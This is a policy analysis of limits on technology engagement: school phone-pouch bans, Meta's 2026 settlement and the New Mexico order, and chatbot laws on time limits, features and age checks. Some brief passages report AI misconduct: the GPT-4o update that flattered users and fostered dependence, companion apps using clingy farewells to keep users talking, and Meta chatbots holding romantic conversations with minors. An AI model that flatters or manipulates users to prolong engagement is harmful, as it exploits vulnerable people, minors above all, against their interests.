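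Access alone may not be enough, though. Giving pupils computers and internet connections has not consistently improved their results. In the Maryland trial, the students whom wider access is meant to help seem to have lost the most, and Walker and colleagues found little evidence on whether AI narrows or widens gaps between students. Other universities could follow Maryland by first introducing a chatbot in randomly chosen courses. Some students would get access a term later, but the university would learn whether the chatbot was helping students before renewing it.

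### Phones and distraction in class

Students can also lose learning time to their phones during lessons. Over three years, two-thirds of American states passed laws restricting phones in schools, according to the New York Times' *Did School Cellphone Bans Work?* (2026). Supporters hoped the bans would reduce distraction and bullying and improve attendance and test scores.

Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026) tested these hopes in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, the largest study so far, using data from about 4,600 schools. They examined one strict kind of ban, in which pupils lock their phones in pouches for the school day. They compared the change in results after schools adopted pouches with the change over the same period in schools that hadn't. This method is weaker than random assignment because schools that buy pouches may be making other changes too.

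With the pouches, the share of students using phones in class for non-academic purposes fell from 61% to 13%, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *What did the largest study on school cellphone bans find*. Location signals from phones in the schools fell by only about 30%, but City Journal's *Do School Phone Bans Work?* explains that the signals included those from teachers' phones and some from phones inside the pouches. Teachers also reported less distraction, according to The 74's *Five Things to Know About Largest Cell Phone Ban Study* (2026).

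Test scores hardly changed, rising modestly in high schools, mainly in maths, and falling slightly in middle schools. The researchers think younger, more impulsive pupils may have replaced their phones with other disruptive behaviour, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. The study found little effect on attendance, online bullying or pupils' own ratings of their attention in class.

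Pupils' wellbeing fell in the first year, when disciplinary incidents also rose. By the second year, wellbeing was 0.16 standard deviations higher than it would have been without the pouches, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. This gain was larger than that of adults in the experiments that paid them to use social media less, although the measures differ.

Phones may still harm learning in class even though test scores stayed flat. Many of the comparison schools probably had phone rules of their own, in which case the study measured what pouches add to milder restrictions. Pupils may also have turned to other distractions, including laptops, which the pouches don't cover. If short videos reduce people's capacity for sustained attention, which remains unproven, locking phones away until the afternoon may not restore it in pupils who watch for hours at home.

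## Laws, settlements and design changes that limit engagement

Courts, legislators and companies have mostly tried to change particular products at all hours, whereas school phone pouches block every app but only during the school day. Their measures affect how long people can use a product, what features it has, what its maker trains it to do, how old its users must be, or who can sue when it causes harm. Meta's settlement with American states in August 2026 combines several of these measures.

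### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta settled with state attorneys general on 26 August, in the second week of a trial in Oakland, California. The states had accused it of encouraging excessive use among minors, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, has approved the agreement.

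The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), announced a settlement total of $17 billion, while Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives about $18 billion. The difference is Texas's separate deal for more than $1 billion, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains. Some reports count 51 attorneys general and others 52, also because of Texas. Both totals include money that Meta may never have to pay.

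| Agreement | Guaranteed | Conditional on rivals | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories | About $12 billion | About $5 billion | $17.1 billion |
| The same, plus Texas | About $12.7 billion | About $5.3 billion | About $18 billion |

Meta will pay in annual instalments over ten years. The guaranteed part averages $1.27 billion a year, or about two days of Meta's advertising revenue at the rate it reported for the second quarter of 2026.

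Meta owes the conditional part of its settlement payment only if YouTube and TikTok make matching payments and adopt a one-hour daily limit for teenagers, a night block and age checks. Half of that part depends on YouTube's payment and half on TikTok's. If the two companies accept similar rules, Meta must also tighten its own daily limit and lengthen its night block, according to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026).

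Meta has publicly urged YouTube and TikTok to join its settlement. If they did, Meta would lose fewer teenagers to them, but it would also owe another $5.3 billion. YouTube and TikTok have little reason to pay that much to join a competitor's settlement, unless they expect the states to sue them next. Calvert thinks they might see the payments as a way to avoid such lawsuits.

The two states outside these agreements are New Mexico, which had already won in court, and Florida. In August, a judge in New Mexico's First Judicial District Court ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for mental health treatment, in addition to the jury's $375 million penalty. He also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram, set out in the court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The table compares the main terms for users under 18.

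| | Settlement | New Mexico order |
|---|---|---|
| Total time on Facebook and Instagram | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts the limit | 90 hours a month |
| Night | No access from midnight to 6am, by default | No push notifications from 10pm to 7am |
| School hours | No push notifications from 8am to 3pm, by default | The same, during the school year |
| Number of likes on posts | Hidden by default | Hidden by default |
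| Feed | Option to have a non-personalised feed and to turn off autoplay | No change |
| Meta's chatbots | No specific ban on romantic conversations | No romantic or sexualised conversations |
| Duration | Ten years for most terms | Five years |

### Limits on time

The New Mexico cap averages about three hours a day, but teenagers can use the hours whenever they like. Someone who spends two and a half hours a day on Instagram would reach the settlement's limit every evening but not New Mexico's. Both limits would affect the heaviest users. Meta's data showed that the top 1% of New Mexico teenagers spent at least 290 minutes a day, or about 145 hours a month, on Facebook alone, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

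Parents can lift the settlement's daily limit, but the New Mexico order does not mention parents being able to lift its monthly cap. The settlement's time limit and night block don't apply to direct messages, so a teenager can still message a friend at 1am. Meta says it will count time across multiple accounts if it detects that they belong to the same person.

Under the settlement, Meta must also show teenagers a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and when they reach 60 and 90 minutes in a day. Gioino (2026) writes in *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that these prompts are easy to ignore and that the child advocacy group Fairplay doubts they will work.

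Laws on chatbots have mostly required reminders rather than limits. California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which it defines by their ability to meet a user's social needs, so it can apply to apps that aren't sold as companions. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to remind users of all ages at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person.

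A teenager who confides in a companion chatbot for 40 minutes every night would never see the three-hour reminder, yet the trials of chatbot use suggest that daily conversations much shorter than three hours are enough for attachment to grow. Reminding users that the chatbot is not human may also achieve little, since most already know this.

California went beyond reminders in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to LAist's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

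Companies have introduced some time controls themselves. OpenAI's ChatGPT shows break reminders during long sessions, and parental controls added in September 2025 let parents set hours when their child can't use it and turn off memory and voice. The parental controls work only if a parent and child link their accounts. The child can later unlink them, but ChatGPT then notifies the parent.

### Changes to features

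Neither the settlement nor the New Mexico order bans infinite scroll. Under the settlement, a teenager who turns off autoplay will have to tap or swipe to see more, but the feed still has no end. The feed is also personalised by default. The teenager or a parent can change this, and Meta must remind teenagers of the alternative from time to time.

The New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, did not restrict Meta's use of infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms, even though he agreed that they contribute to problematic use. He gave two main reasons. Meta's rivals use the same features, so restricting only Meta could unreasonably harm its ability to compete. The features also determine how people see other users' posts, so ordering changes to them might conflict with Section 230 or the First Amendment.

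Push notifications and like counts were easier to restrict because they have less to do with the posts. Meta can hide a photo's like count without changing who sees the photo. A 2020 Meta presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent, which suggests that the company expected notifications to affect use.

Biedscheid also rejected New Mexico's proposals on algorithms as "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". He compared them to putting a factory in receivership to stop its pollution. A court can check whether a notification arrived at 11pm much more easily than whether a ranking system gives enough weight to a teenager's wellbeing.

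Critics told PBS that the order left out some of the platforms' most harmful features. Under Biedscheid's reasoning, legislators and regulators could still act on those features, because they can impose the same rule on every company. The European Commission is trying to do this under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. In July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that Instagram and Facebook breach the act through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and their recommender systems. It had named the same four features in its preliminary findings on TikTok in February. The Commission could fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if its final decision goes against the company.

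New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 defines an addictive feed by how it selects posts rather than by how long people spend on it. With some exceptions, a feed counts as addictive if it recommends or ranks posts using information about the user or their device. Companies will need a parent's consent to show such a feed to a minor, or to send the minor notifications about it between midnight and 6am. The act allows a chronological feed of accounts the minor has chosen to follow.

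This definition is easier to enforce than a ban on addictive design, because a regulator can check what data a feed uses without proving that anyone is addicted. It is broad enough to cover a feed that uses a child's viewing history to recommend chemistry lessons, but it excludes chronological feeds, even those full of posts the child finds hard to stop looking at. The restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general, Letitia James, finalises the rules she proposed in September 2025.

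California's September 2026 package also restricts teenagers' use of "addictive" social media. According to PPC Land, a federal judge in California found on 5 August, the day before Biedscheid's order, that algorithmic feeds shown to minors are not protected speech. The ruling may reduce some of the legal uncertainty about such laws, though other courts could disagree.

### Limits on training aims

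Hiding likes or capping use doesn't change what a company trains its models to do. If teenagers can spend only two hours a day on Instagram, Meta gains nothing by keeping them for a third, but it still has reason to make sure they spend the full two hours there rather than on TikTok. It can also rank posts exactly as before.

An early version of California's Senate Bill 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final law concentrates on disclosure, sexual content involving minors and how chatbots respond when someone mentions suicide.

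In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures that would bar providers from designing human-like AI services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users psychologically or making them dependent. Providers would also have to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, let people leave easily, and stop the service promptly when a user said they wanted to stop. The last requirement would rule out the clingy farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

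A ban on making people dependent is hard to apply when nobody intended the dependence. For example, after the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, OpenAI could probably have told a regulator truthfully that dependence was never its goal. The draft's rule about leaving is easier to test, because auditors can say goodbye to a chatbot several hundred times and tally its responses.

Biedscheid's order addresses what Meta's chatbots do, regardless of what Meta intended. Meta had argued at length that teenagers get around its age checks and other safety tools, yet he wrote that it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people didn't use its chatbots as instructed. He therefore told Meta to prevent romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with minors, not just prohibit them in its rules.

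### Age of access

Some governments have decided to ban younger teenagers from social media. Australia's ban for under-16s took effect in December 2025, and France approved one for under-15s in July 2026. Florida's law bars children of 13 and under and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. A court lifted an injunction against it in 2025, but the legal challenge continues, according to Orlando Weekly.

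In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited these conversations to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit gradually. Minors could still use its characters in other ways, such as making stories and videos. This is a much bigger change than a reminder, because it removes the part of the product that users were most likely to become attached to.

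All such rules depend on knowing users' ages. In early 2026 OpenAI began using software that estimates, from behaviour and account details, whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. Adults it wrongly treats as minors can prove their age, for example with a selfie. The settlement gives Meta a year to distinguish children under 13, teenagers and adults to a required standard of accuracy.

Biedscheid called age verification the key to making Meta's platforms safe for adolescents, but he ordered less of it than New Mexico wanted. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, so he concluded that he couldn't order Meta to request or track such data, even to find out a child's age. The law also makes it harder for Meta to train software to recognise young children, because the training would require their data.

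He described the remaining measures as "far from ideal or sufficient". Meta must ask for proof of age from New Mexico users who its software predicts are under 13, and mark their accounts for deletion if they don't provide it within 30 days. It must also try to build a better prediction model within two years. The minimum age for joining is the hardest to check because 13-year-olds seldom have a driving licence or a credit history.

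Meta wants app stores to verify users' ages and share them with developers. This would save dozens of apps from running separate checks and shift much of the work from Meta to Apple and Google. Biedscheid could not order this because neither the app stores nor the phone companies were parties to the case.

### Liability and enforcement

The settlement gives parents no new right to sue Meta if the company breaks the terms, so enforcement is up to the participating governments and the courts. Individuals and school districts can still bring their own claims for harm. California's Senate Bill 243, by contrast, lets a person injured by a violation sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

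An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance with the settlement for five years, according to Gioino. The auditor can examine internal data and documents, interview staff and report concerns to a committee of attorneys general. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness, but the auditor's other recommendations aren't binding. The public will get summaries of the auditor's reports. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the full reports would probably stay confidential, making it hard for parents and researchers to judge the results themselves. The settlement also provides for a foundation to study teenagers' wellbeing online, according to Scientific American.

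New Mexico will have no such auditor. Biedscheid refused to appoint a monitor because the state wanted one who could also set acceptable levels of harm and demand changes to the product. Instead, Meta must report on its own progress twice a year. If it appeals and posts a bond, the five-year period pauses until the appeal ends. The order also sets minimum protections that Meta may not weaken, including parts of the Teen Accounts that it introduced in 2024 and could otherwise withdraw at any time.

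Courts have also become less willing to accept Section 230 as a defence. Biedscheid rejected it because New Mexico's claim was about the platforms' design, not what users had posted. The highest court in Massachusetts reached a similar conclusion in April 2026. Section 230 can still limit the remedies, as it did for infinite scroll in New Mexico, so a company may have to pay for the effects of a feature that a court won't order it to remove.

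Congress has not passed a comparable national law. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to protect minors from certain harms, has stalled for years, although Fairplay says more than three-quarters of the Senate supports it. The act and the App Store Accountability Act, a bill on age checks by app stores, got through committee in March 2026 but had stalled again by late August. In October 2025, senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors.

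Without national rules, companies face different limits in different states, and small states have less leverage than large ones. In April, Meta threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico rather than make the changes the state sought, a threat it could hardly make to 47 states at once.

### Whether limits reduce use or move it elsewhere

The best evidence that time limits can reduce use is still Allcott and colleagues' experiment with adults. Participants' total use of social apps and browsers fell, so they hadn't just switched from Instagram to YouTube. But they had chosen their own limits, and teenagers may try harder to get around limits imposed on them.

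A time limit that users can easily override can have almost no effect on use. In 2023 TikTok gave users under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day, after which they could enter a passcode and continue. In the company's tests, average use among teenagers fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported in 2024. The same documents listed improved public trust through media coverage as one measure of the tool's success.

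The settlement's limit should be more effective, because only a parent can lift it. How much more effective depends on how many parents agree to lift it when asked, how many teenagers claim to be adults and how well Meta detects second accounts. According to Gioino, children have fooled age-estimation software by drawing facial hair on their faces.

Even strict limits may not reduce heavy use. In 2019 China restricted minors to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 7 billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming had become less common. The data didn't show players' ages, so an increase in adults' play could have hidden a fall among minors. The study also covered only part of the industry, and only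 the period before China tightened the rules in 2021. Still, the result is a reason to check what people do after a limit comes into force instead of assuming that they obey it.

Meta argues that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". It has an interest in saying this because it wants its rivals to accept the same limits, and its announcement gives no figures. Biedscheid made a similar prediction about strict age checks at sign-up. Some movement is very likely, since a 15-year-old who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok a few seconds later. But if someone replaces only half of the lost time, the limit still reduces their total use.

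An experiment with students by Bursztyn and colleagues suggests that a limit may be easier to accept when it applies to everyone than when it applies to a single child. If Instagram locks out all of a teenager's classmates at midnight, she misses little by going to sleep. This advantage shrinks if they all move to another app, which is the best argument for extending the limit to TikTok and YouTube.

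If Meta applies the settlement only in participating states, researchers could measure these effects by comparing teenagers in Florida with similar ones across the border in Georgia before and after the changes. They would need to record total phone use and sleep as well as time on Meta's apps, because the auditor could see a fall in Instagram use as a success even if teenagers had spent all of that time on YouTube instead. Different state laws could complicate the comparison, but it would still be more informative than Meta's figures alone.

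There is less evidence about limits on chatbots. A reminder probably helps people who have lost track of time more than people who know how late it is and dread stopping. A company could test this by randomly varying when reminders appear, then checking whether users leave, come back ten minutes later or open another chatbot. Users of a companion chatbot with a limit can easily switch to a general chatbot without one.

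### Objections and replies

Some object on free-speech grounds that these measures restrict what minors can see and how companies present it. Critics cited by Calvert say courts would have struck down some of the settlement's terms if legislators had imposed them by statute. A company can agree to more than a government could lawfully demand, especially under threat of large penalties, and the states were seeking roughly $200 billion. Some call the result "regulatory capture via litigation" because Meta helped write rules that it now wants its competitors to follow.

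Supporters can reply that most of the terms don't depend on what a post says. Muting notifications during school, for example, affects political messages and dance videos equally. A night block or daily limit is harder to defend this way, because it cuts off access to all posts, including news. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objects that the settlement limits all children's access regardless of their individual needs. Parents can adjust many of the settings, which partly answers this objection, but that doesn't help a teenager whose parents are absent or hostile.

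People also disagree about whether these rules give parents too much responsibility or too little. Fairplay thinks the settlement relies too heavily on parental tools when it should restrict harmful features. Texas Policy Research worries in *Meta Settlement Raises Texas Parental Rights Questions* that governments are taking over decisions that belong to families. Default limits are a compromise, since they protect children whose parents never open the settings but let other parents change them.

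Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because a platform can't identify the minors among its users without also checking adults. In March 2024, Instagram had about 1.03 million adult users and 195,000 users aged 13 to 17 in New Mexico. If age-prediction software got 5% of each group wrong, it would treat about 52,000 adults as teenagers and miss about 9,800 teenagers. The adults would then have to upload a document or a selfie to get their normal accounts back. Stricter software would catch more teenagers but require more adults to do this.

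Companies can reduce the privacy risk of age checks by deleting documents after a check, or by using an outside service that confirms only whether someone is over 18, but the data could still leak. Some measures need no age check. A platform could offer everyone a non-personalised feed, and a companion app could let everyone leave without trying to persuade them to stay.

Limits on chatbots could also take away support. A teenager might reach a session limit while describing a panic attack, and some of Character.AI's younger users probably lost a source of comfort. Operators could reduce the risk by ending sessions gradually and letting conversations about immediate danger continue until the person has reached human help. But if expressing distress always extended a session, lonely users would have a reason to do it, and if all emotional conversations were exempt, the limits wouldn't cover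 the use that most worries critics.

Some people regard efforts to limit engagement as a moral panic like earlier ones about comic books and television. They can point to the small average effects of social media on wellbeing and the lack of long trials of chatbots with minors. Their argument is strongest against bans, which impose a certain loss on every young user to prevent an uncertain harm to some. It is weaker against measures such as muting notifications at night or letting users say goodbye without pressing them to stay, which inconvenience users little even if the fears are exaggerated. It is also hard to explain as moral panic why many adults want help using these products less themselves.
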